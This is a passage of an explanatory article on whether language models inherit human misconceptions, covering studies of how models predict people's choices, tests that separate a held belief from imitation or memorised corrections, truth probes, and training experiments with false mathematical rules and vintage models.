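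These two studies look at what models choose for themselves, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues, those choices were hard to tell apart from the models' predictions of what people would choose. GPT-4o's own choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, and its predictions at 0.94. To predict a person's choice, it may have worked out the best option and assumed that the person would take it.

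Post-training may also give models misconceptions about people, since it rewards answers that human raters approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The models had to predict 10,050 real decisions in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer in bargaining or cooperate with a partner who had cheated before. The researchers took each prediction directly from the probabilities the model gave the possible answers, so no model reasoned first.

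The base model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the quality checks. When both models received identical prompts, the base model was still the better predictor about five times as often as the post-trained one, so the difference did not come from the prompt format. But the post-trained versions did better in single-round games, in the first round of longer games and on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave, which helps it predict them when they act roughly as theory recommends, but not once they start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. The counts show which model was better in each pair but not by how much.

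This complicates the case for inheritance. Post-training improved predictions about lotteries, so it can't fully explain GPT-4o's errors about gambles, which appeared mainly when the model reasoned at length. Base models learn from text alone, so if text were the source of the rationality assumption, they should have it at least as strongly as their post-trained versions. Yet they predicted long interactions better. Base models may still overestimate people's rationality, only less than post-trained models do. The study can't rule this out, because it ranked the models without measuring how far each one erred towards rationality.

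A habit of calculating explains the gamble results at least as well as an inherited theory of people does. The inferences about preferences are harder to explain that way, especially those about electric shocks. A test could separate these explanations by having people, base models and post-trained models predict the same choices, without the sentence about maximising dollars. If the error comes from text, the base models' predictions should lean towards rationality on the same problems where human forecasters' predictions do.

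### Biases that grow and biases that shrink

Larger models are not more rational in every respect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is given some evidence.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50 percent chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second, so a forecaster who expects most people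 to choose the same option in both parts will be wrong about one of them.

On preference questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 mostly answered as people do on one of six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On belief questions, newer and larger models answered less like people and were right more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

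A forecasting task gave a similar result. Models used a chart of a randomly varying quantity to predict its next values. The small models made the human mistake of predicting that recent highs and lows would last longer than they do. The large ones avoided this mistake when forecasting one step ahead, but not five steps ahead.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it find the statistically correct answer. Alternatively, the models may have remembered the answers, since they were given the original questions, which textbooks have discussed for decades. Textbooks give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles they usually report what most people chose. A model that remembered these texts well would answer the puzzles correctly and choose the same gambles as most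 people. This pattern also fits the prediction that errors with written corrections fade first.

The trend in preferences did not last. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested chose much less like people. Neither study asked models to predict anyone else's choices, and a model with human-like preferences can still expect other people to be rational.

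### Guessing what other people will guess

Some researchers have tested expectations about people with a game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as half. If you expect the others to pick at random, the average will be 50, so you should pick about 25. If you expect them to have thought of that, you should pick about 12. Players who continued this reasoning forever would all pick 0. Real people stop after a step or two, so the winner is the player who best judges how many steps the others will take.

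In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game that people had played in earlier experiments. Each model played each version 50 times, with a description of its opponents. All five adjusted sensibly to these descriptions. For example, they picked lower numbers against people who had scored well on a test of reflective thinking. They also mostly picked lower numbers than people had. HSE University announced in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that the models often played "too smart" and lost.

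The numbers are more mixed, because a player has to guess below the average to win. The fourth column of the table shows roughly what a model should have picked if its 17 opponents played like the people in the original experiments. The other columns on the right show the models' average picks.

| Opponents | Target | People's average | Best pick | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
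|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1/2 of average | 27 | 13 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Students | 2/3 of average | 37 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 of average | 29 | 19 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| Game theory conference | 2/3 of average | 19 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

Of these 20 average picks, 11 were too low and 9 were too high. Only Llama 4 Maverick consistently overestimated people. GPT-4o's pick of 20 in the first game makes sense only if it expected the students to average about 40, which underestimates them.

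The picks also may not reflect the models' own reasoning. The prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model might have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, whatever the opponent picks. None of the models' 500 answers in the two-player games explained this. Most people miss it too, and in the original experiment only 10 percent of the students picked 0. The models may have picked up this error from people, but a model that failed to think the rules through would also make it.

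Other studies of the game disagree, and results vary so much between models that one model's result is weak evidence of how another will play. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that model-based agents reasoned at most one step ahead, less than people do. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that reasoning models did far better than other models and could outperform people. Alekseenko and colleagues compared Llama models and found that the average pick in the first game fell from 49 for the smallest model to 21 for the largest.

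### Agents that negotiate with, advise or predict people

The best evidence of a problem for agents comes from negotiation. Suppose a buyer has turned down two low offers and an agent is about to make a third, slightly better one. A rational buyer would accept if the offer beats the alternatives, but a real one may be annoyed and refuse. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models were worse than their base versions at predicting what people do in situations like this one, where the two sides have a history. Nearly all agents run on post-trained models, but a developer could use a base model to predict the buyer's response and a post-trained model to conduct the negotiation.

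People may also behave differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. In most of the games that Shapira and colleagues used, nobody told the players that their opponent was a language model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play the guessing game for money against other people and against language models. Players picked significantly lower numbers against the models, and many more picked 0. People with strong strategic reasoning accounted for most of the difference. An agent that expects rational opponents may therefore predict people more accurately when they know it is a machine.

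Models can also learn an opponent's habits during play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer programs that reasoned a set number of steps ahead. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to each program and did better than people. In another game, GPT-4.1 did much worse than people at first but matched them when it had to predict its opponent's next move before making its own. A program that follows a fixed rule is usually easier to predict than a person, so these results don't show that GPT-5 would predict people as well.

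Advising someone involves the reverse inference, from what they did to what they want. An employee may have kept the default pension contribution only because they never opened the letter about it. An agent that assumes people choose rationally will conclude that the employee prefers cash now to savings later, and will recommend keeping the contribution low. Similarly, an agent that reorders a patient's supplements may take repeated purchases as evidence that the supplements work, when the patient has counted only the times they recovered. A supervisor would probably not notice either mistake, because people make the same inference from other people's choices.

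Companies and researchers also use models to simulate people, for example to test a price or a policy before launching it. Liu and colleagues warn that these simulated people may be too rational to be a useful guide. Asking a person whether their behaviour looks realistic is a poor safeguard, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. Companies and researchers need to compare the simulated choices with records of what real customers did.

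## Telling a held belief from imitation, recall or a surface cue

Suppose a model says the drone's package will land directly below the point of release. Many people would say the same, but this answer alone doesn't show that the model holds the straight-down belief. The model may have imitated someone who holds it, recalled the answer to a similar question or reacted to a word in the prompt. An agent holds a belief if it relies on the same assumption whatever the wording, setting or task. A tester can look for this in stages, starting with the easiest checks.

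### Changing the wording

The tester first rephrases the question, for example by replacing the drone with a cyclist who drops a bottle, or by turning the question into a scene in a story. If the error disappears in most versions, it depended on the wording. The tester should also put the opposite claim to the model in a separate conversation. If the model accepts both that the package lands directly below the release point and that it lands further ahead, it is just agreeing with whichever claim it is given.

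Sometimes a single phrase triggers the error. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested GPT-3 on puzzles like this one: a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 answered $160, which is what people get when they subtract one number from the other. With the "more than" phrase removed, GPT-3 got every puzzle of this type right. Similar changes to two other types of puzzle brought its accuracy to 86 and 98 percent. So GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic, but removing the phrase also made the puzzles easier, and a fairer test would remove the cue while keeping the problem just as hard.

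To check for imitation, the tester changes who seems to be speaking. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) asked three early models, GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, and all three chose the metal. The models then had to continue a sentence that described this answer as "what most people say, but in reality", and GPT-3 wrote that the two weigh the same. The new wording contains no information about weight, so GPT-3 could already produce the right answer and had probably given the popular one because it was the more likely continuation.

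Luminous and OPT completed the prompt with the claim that the feathers are heavier, which contradicts the popular answer but is also wrong. If the question had allowed only two answers, rejecting the popular one would have looked the same as knowing the correct one. A question about where the package lands should therefore offer a third option, such as behind the release point.

A model that makes the error only when writing a confused character's dialogue is imitating. If it makes the error only after the user has stated it, it may be agreeing with the user, as some models did in the test of psychology myths.

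### Changing the facts so that the correction no longer applies

Rewording a question may not reveal that a model has only learned the refutation of a myth as a pattern. To detect this, the tester has to change the facts so that the popular answer becomes right. For example, a package dropped from a moving drone lands ahead of the release point, but if the drone is hovering, the package lands directly below it (ignoring wind). A model that has only learned that "directly below" is the wrong answer to such questions will still answer that the package lands further ahead.

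ChatGPT made a mistake of this kind when Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, asked it whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the feathers are heavier. ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, even though it gave the correct conversion in the same answer. Roitblat then searched the web for versions of the question. The usual version, with a pound of each, had 4,750 results in one word order and 1,240 in the other. The version comparing a kilogram with a pound had one result, posted after the model's training. Search counts are only a rough guide to what a model has read, but the difference here is very large.

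The early models had fallen for the trick question, whereas ChatGPT treated a plain question as a trick. An inattentive person might also make ChatGPT's mistake, but people seem to make it less often than models do. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg. Nine models got 84.9 percent of the originals right but 50.7 percent of the altered ones. For 100 people, the figures were 50.5 and 80.5 percent. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

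The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. But remembering a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, yet Claude got 35 percent of the altered riddles right and Gemini got 86 percent.

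A model might also fail an altered question because it can't solve the problem in any form. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found a way to check this. One of their puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is easy, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and turn maroon with it. The researchers made 97 puzzles trivial in this way, then retold 64 of the easy versions in new settings, such as football fans switching teams.

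On those 64 puzzles, OpenAI's o1 solved 77 percent of the originals, 50 percent of the easy versions and 59 percent of the retold easy versions. All nine models given this test did better on the easy versions when they were retold, so memory of the original puzzles was part of the problem. It was probably not the whole problem, since retelling recovered only a third of o1's loss. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals in this subset, but on the full set it scored 88 percent on the originals and 74 percent on the easy versions.

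These results also affect how to interpret correct answers. A model that passes the classic test but fails the altered one has memorised a correction and may be unable to identify when it applies. If it answers "directly below" for both the moving drone and the hovering one, it may hold the straight-down belief or be ignoring the drone's speed for some other reason.

### Comparing quick answers with reasoned ones

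The next check is whether the model has the right knowledge but isn't using it. The simplest test is to ask for the missing fact in a new conversation, for example whether a dropped package keeps the drone's forward speed. If the model can't answer correctly, its error may be an ordinary knowledge gap.

The tester can also compare answers with and without written reasoning. Requiring an immediate answer is the closest equivalent to putting a model under time pressure, because the model can't write out intermediate steps, reread them and build on them.

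Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models 150 puzzles of this kind in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a later version of the GPT-3 study, and compared them with people. The full study had 455 human participants. The table shows how often each answered correctly and how often it made the mistake the puzzle was designed to trigger.

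| Who answered | Right | Expected mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave answers that made no sense, so the human-looking mistake appeared only once models were good enough to follow the question. It then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Written reasoning partly explains the improvement, but GPT-4 still got 88 percent right without written reasoning.

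The third row is the most useful for a tester. With algebra, GPT-3 made far fewer of the expected mistakes, but most of them were replaced by other mistakes. An accuracy score would show a modest improvement but not this change in the type of mistake. The change suggests that GPT-3's human-looking answers had hidden a weak ability to solve the puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had enough mathematical ability, partly because it improved a lot after seeing solved examples. However, one type of puzzle can be solved by repeating a number from the question and another by subtracting one from a number, so the examples may only have taught it a rule.

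The same study used 50 questions with a false assumption, such as one that put Barcelona's Sagrada Família in the wrong city and asked who designed it. When a model named Antoni Gaudí without pointing out the error, the researchers asked it separately where the church is. They counted the first answer as a human-like slip only if the model answered this second question correctly. GPT-3 made such slips on 72 percent of the questions. Telling it to check for invalid assumptions reduced this to 28 percent, so it often had the relevant fact but had not used it.

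Those models are now outdated, but reasoning often helps newer ones too, as it did when GPT-5.2 answered the question about water on a frictionless slope. In *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP*, a 2024 paper on prompting, OpenAI's o1-preview had to choose the heaviest of several weights, including a pound of feathers and three pounds of air. It considered whether this was the old trick question, decided that it wasn't, and correctly chose the air.

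But reasoning can also lead a model to answer the familiar version of a problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Prompts asking for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

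If an error disappears with reasoning, the model has the knowledge to avoid it but doesn't use that knowledge in quick answers. This still matters for an agent that has to make some decisions quickly. If the error survives, the tester should check the reasoning for the folk assumption itself, such as a statement that the package loses its forward speed once the drone releases it. That would be much better evidence of a belief than the answer alone, though the written steps don't always reliably show how a model reached its answer. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but it adapted the proof from the hard version instead of using the simple solution of pairing the purple and yellow chameleons.

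### Checking whether the belief affects other judgements

A belief that a model really relies on should influence its answers even when nobody asks about it. Psychologists have long seen this effect in how people judge arguments. For example, people often accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

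In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The people and all five models judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with prior expectations about what is true. Arguments that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even among arguments of the same kind.

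Another of their tasks is a famous card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but people often choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Three of the five models also did clearly better with realistic rules, and the other two showed a smaller advantage that may have been due to chance. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", content made no detectable difference to accuracy.

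The expectations in these problems were mostly correct, so the results don't show that models hold misconceptions, but the method would also work for testing them. A tester could write invalid arguments with the same form but different conclusions, either that packages dropped from a moving drone land directly below the release point or that they land further ahead. If a model accepted the first kind more often, the belief that dropped objects fall straight down would be affecting its logic. Lampinen and colleagues also used versions with nonsense words, which show how often a model accepts invalid arguments when it has no expectations about the conclusion.

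### Looking for the belief inside the model

Developers and researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also use a probe. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers, often thousands of numbers long. To build a linear probe for truth, researchers take four steps:

1. They collect true and false sentences, matched as closely as possible for subject, length and wording.
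2. They run each sentence through the model and record the list of numbers at one layer, usually at the last word.
3. They fit a weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones.
4. They test the weights on sentences that played no part in the fitting, ideally about other subjects.

The score is w · x + b, where x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers call a truth direction if sentences further along it are more likely to be true. To test for the straight-down belief, one would run the sentence "A package dropped from a moving drone lands directly below the release point" through the model and check whether its score is positive.

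Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes fitted to simple statements on one subject, such as where cities are, often worked on other subjects. Changing a model's activity along the direction that separated true statements from false ones could also make it treat a false statement as true. In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues fitted probes to an early version of Meta's Llama as it processed answers to TruthfulQA. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones about 83 percent of the time, although the model often gave false answers. So a model may represent the truth and still repeat a popular falsehood.

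A probe that seems to detect truth may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies it. This risk is especially high with TruthfulQA, because the style of many of its answers reveals whether they are true. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not".

A probe fitted to ordinary facts can't distinguish what is true from what most writers believe, because for most such facts the two are the same. If it gives a positive score to a folk misconception such as the straight-down sentence, that could mean the model treats the sentence as true, or only that the probe detected that many people would agree with it. The sentences used for fitting should therefore include popular falsehoods and unpopular truths that the model gets right however it is asked.

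Even a good probe shows only that information is present in the model, and the model may never use it. In an example from physics, *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested whether models that accept images could judge if the events in a video were physically plausible. In one implausible video, a dropped ball stops in mid-air. On GRASP, one of the two sets of videos, the best models averaged at most 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 80 percent for people.

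The researchers then fitted probes to the activity of nine open models. In InternVL 2.5, a probe on the vision part was right 85 percent of the time. Probes on the language part did worse in all nine models, though still better than chance. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the vision part picks up the relevant information and the language part fails to use it. On the harder set of videos, IntPhys 2, every probe was at chance, so the models may never have picked up the information from those videos.

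The 85 percent figure probably overstates what the models understood. The probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, so they can combine information in ways that a linear probe cannot, and possibly in ways the model itself never does. GRASP also has only 16 kinds of scene, and the probes seem to have been fitted and tested on videos of the same scenes. A probe could then learn that a ball in a certain place means "implausible" in one scene, without learning anything general about gravity. Fitting the probes on some scenes and testing them on others would help rule this out.

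To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues shifted Alpaca's activations along the directions their probes had found, and its truthfulness score roughly doubled. In the package example, researchers would change the activations that seem to represent the drone's forward speed and check whether the predicted landing point moves. If it doesn't, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use in its answer.

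### Giving people and models the same conditions

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows arithmetic. Comparisons between people and models often confuse the two because people and models are tested under different conditions.

The riddle study, for example, compared people who had no time limit and wrote their answers on paper with nine models that did not use extended reasoning. On altered riddles, the people scored 80.5 percent and the models 50.7. This shows how those models perform when they answer quickly, but they might well do better with reasoning on. Comparisons can also be unfair to people, who have not usually read thousands of pages about the puzzle beforehand.

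Lampinen and colleagues were more careful about this. They had both people and models choose exactly two cards in the card puzzle, so that the answers had the same format. They also analyzed people who took longer separately, and found that they did better. They cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. It would be odd to conclude from this that mathematicians can't do logic, so we should be just as cautious about concluding it of a model that makes the same mistake.

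A fair comparison of people and models gives both the same instructions, the same answer options and equivalent chances to think, and examines their wrong answers as well as their scores. Someone who only wants to know whether an agent is safe to use should instead test it with the prompt, tools and reasoning settings it will have at work, because its performance under those conditions determines the outcome. Its underlying competence matters mainly for working out how to fix errors.

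### Reading the results together

No single check is enough to distinguish a held belief from imitation, recall or a surface cue, but some combinations of results are fairly clear. Even the strongest combination doesn't show that the error came from the training text.

| Pattern of results | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The error disappears in most rewordings | A surface cue triggered it |
| The error appears only when the text has a mistaken speaker, or after the user states it | Imitation or agreement |
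| The model is right on the classic question but applies the same correction when the facts have changed | It recalls the refutation as a pattern |
| The model doesn't know the underlying fact, and its wrong answers don't resemble people's | A knowledge gap |
| The model makes the human error in quick answers and avoids it with reasoning | A human-like shortcut, with the right knowledge available but unused |
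| A probe separates true from false, but the model states the falsehood | The information is present, and may be unused or overridden |
| The human error survives rewording, a change of speaker and reasoning, and affects other judgements | The model holds the belief |

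## Changing the training material to find the cause

A model can make the same mistakes as people without learning them from human writing. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a model trained only on video. It was worse at spotting physically impossible events when they happened behind a screen, and so were people. Text can't have caused that similarity; the hidden events were simply harder to judge. Similarly, a model could predict that the drone's package will land directly below the release point just because it left out the drone's speed, whatever the writers of its training text believed.

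To test whether a model inherited an error from its training text, researchers have to change that text. Ideally, they would train two models that were identical except that only one had read text containing the error, then check whether only that one made the error. This is impractical for a leading commercial model, partly because nobody can find and remove every passage that assumes dropped objects fall straight down. Researchers have instead trained small models on artificial problems, trained larger ones on old books, and given finished models extra training on invented documents. The small models start with no knowledge but can't reason well, while the finished models can reason but have already read the right answers.

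### Mathematics problems solved rightly and wrongly

Krestnikov ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. The main training texts each contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, and every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each text and measured the probability they assigned to the right and wrong solutions.

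The right solution can beat any single wrong one just because the wrong ones differ from each other, so Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + total P(wrong))

A model that only copied the frequencies in its text would score 50 percent, no matter how many forms the errors could take. The table shows the average shares.

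| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the right solution had a modest advantage over random errors. The result was nearly the same on a second set of problems, at 59.4 percent. The simpler comparison with one wrong solution would have greatly exaggerated this advantage, since the right solution came out ahead on 87 percent of problems.

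Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that weren't in their training data, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they were biased toward errors. In a related test, the smallest models trained only on correct solutions scored 64 percent, when they should have scored close to 100.

When the false solutions all followed one rule, the right solution had no advantage at any model size. The scores are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. How often each kind of solution appeared in the training text mattered much more. The smallest model assigned a higher probability to the false solution on 72 percent of problems when 60 percent of the solutions in the text followed the false rule, and on 90 percent of problems when 80 percent did.

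### The withdrawn explanation and the exception

Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for right answers to compression. Correct mathematics follows a few rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour the truth because it takes less to store. If so, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly a model should favour the truth over it.

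The first version of the paper seemed to confirm this. When the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one, with the rule picked at random for each problem, the right solution won 79 percent of one-to-one comparisons, up from 47 percent. But its share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, because the model had just split the probability it gave to wrong answers between two of them.

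A second experiment used a false rule that relied on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. Longer tables take more storage, but at 86 million parameters the correct solution's share did not rise with table length (55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, respectively). Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments, although it is still in the paper's title.

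The same experiment produced an exception to the main result. A table with one constant amounts to a single consistent false rule, yet the right solution's share against it was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. That may be why it did worse than the other false rules, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result.

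Whether the model can predict the wrong answer from the problem seems to matter more than complexity. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right solution's share was about 55 to 57 percent when the program picked each error at random. It fell to 43 to 45 percent when the error depended on a digit in the problem. The right solution was still more probable than the error the digit determined, so the model may just have become less confident in the right answer.

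### How far a folk theory resembles a false rule

The impetus theory leads to predictable errors of this kind, because anyone who knows the theory can work out the wrong path from the shape of the tube. Krestnikov's results suggest that training will not remove such an error just because it is false.

The same was true of ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals.

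But folk theories differ from these false rules in several ways. People apply them unevenly. For example, Kaiser and colleagues' students expected water to leave a curved tube in a straight line, but didn't expect the same of a ball. Real text also contains clues about which sources to trust, but Krestnikov's problems had none. And a folk theory can conflict with other things people write, such as reports of where a dropped object landed.

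Krestnikov has some evidence that conflicts of this kind favor the right solution. When the problems included checks that linked them to other areas of mathematics, the right solution beat the false rule in 71 percent of comparisons for the smallest models and 61 percent for the largest, compared with 47 and 51 percent without the checks. However, these are one-to-one comparisons, and Krestnikov did not measure the right solution's share of the total.

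Tacit errors involve fewer such conflicts than explicit myths do, and they may also appear in text more often than the truth. The experiments therefore make it plausible that models inherit tacit errors, but they used artificial mistakes in mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Models that have read only old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Writers in 1900 accepted scientific ideas that researchers have since abandoned. If a vintage model with a 1900 cutoff repeats those ideas and a comparable modern model doesn't, the training text is the likely cause.

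GPT-1900, which was trained on text written before 1900, fits this expectation. It favours the concepts of classical physics over later ones, and did so more strongly after extra training on physics texts. When asked about gravity and light, it described something like the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. The model seems to have inherited the science of its era, although its answers alone can't show how a modern model of the same size would have responded. Physicists also stated and defended the ether theory in print, so the result is better evidence about explicit beliefs than about tacit ones.

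Talkie-1930 has a better control. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training this 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and numeracy, but Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved that difference.

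*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two models on questions whose right answers came from texts published between 1831 and 1930. A model's choice was whichever of several answers it gave the highest probability. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie chose the period answer 44 percent of the time and its twin 34 percent. The twins differ only in their training text, so the difference in scores must come from the text, but it may reflect wording as much as belief. Period answers are written in period prose, which Talkie rates as more probable. Many period answers are also still true, and the scores don't separate these from ideas that science has dropped.

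When the models had to write their own answers, however, Talkie scored only 20 to 23 percent on the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent. A modern model can therefore give an 1890s encyclopedia's answer on request without relying on that answer for anything else. To find out what a model has inherited, researchers have to ask it about the world rather than about what people used to think.

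### Size, scanning errors and leaks from later years

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third vintage model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They also tested several models on ARC, a school science test with an easy part and a challenging part.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
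| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

In the first three rows, the models trained on later text are also larger, so their scores may not reflect scientific progress alone. A low score also does not show that a model holds outdated beliefs. The wrong options in ARC are not written to match the science of 1900, so a model that had never learned the topic would fail in the same way.

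Old-fashioned language also affects the scores. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from another test and had a modern model rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 percent. A vintage model may therefore get a modern science question wrong partly because of its phrasing.

Scanning errors are another problem, because the software that turns images of old books into text often does it badly. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on copies that people had typed out, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Garbled text may therefore explain part of Talkie's weakness in knowledge, along with the limits of what the writers of its books knew.

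Finally, text written after the cut-off date can leak into the training data. This matters because one modern textbook could supply the correction that the experiment needs the data to lack. Talkie gave some correct details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced facts about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which Luo and colleagues traced to a library record that dated a long-running series by its first volume. The measured leakage was small, with both models showing knowledge of fewer than 1 percent of the later events that Luo and colleagues asked about. But this is only partly reassuring, because the most accurate version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated just 6 percent of the events from before its cut-off. A model that recalls so little may contain leaked facts that it can't produce on request.

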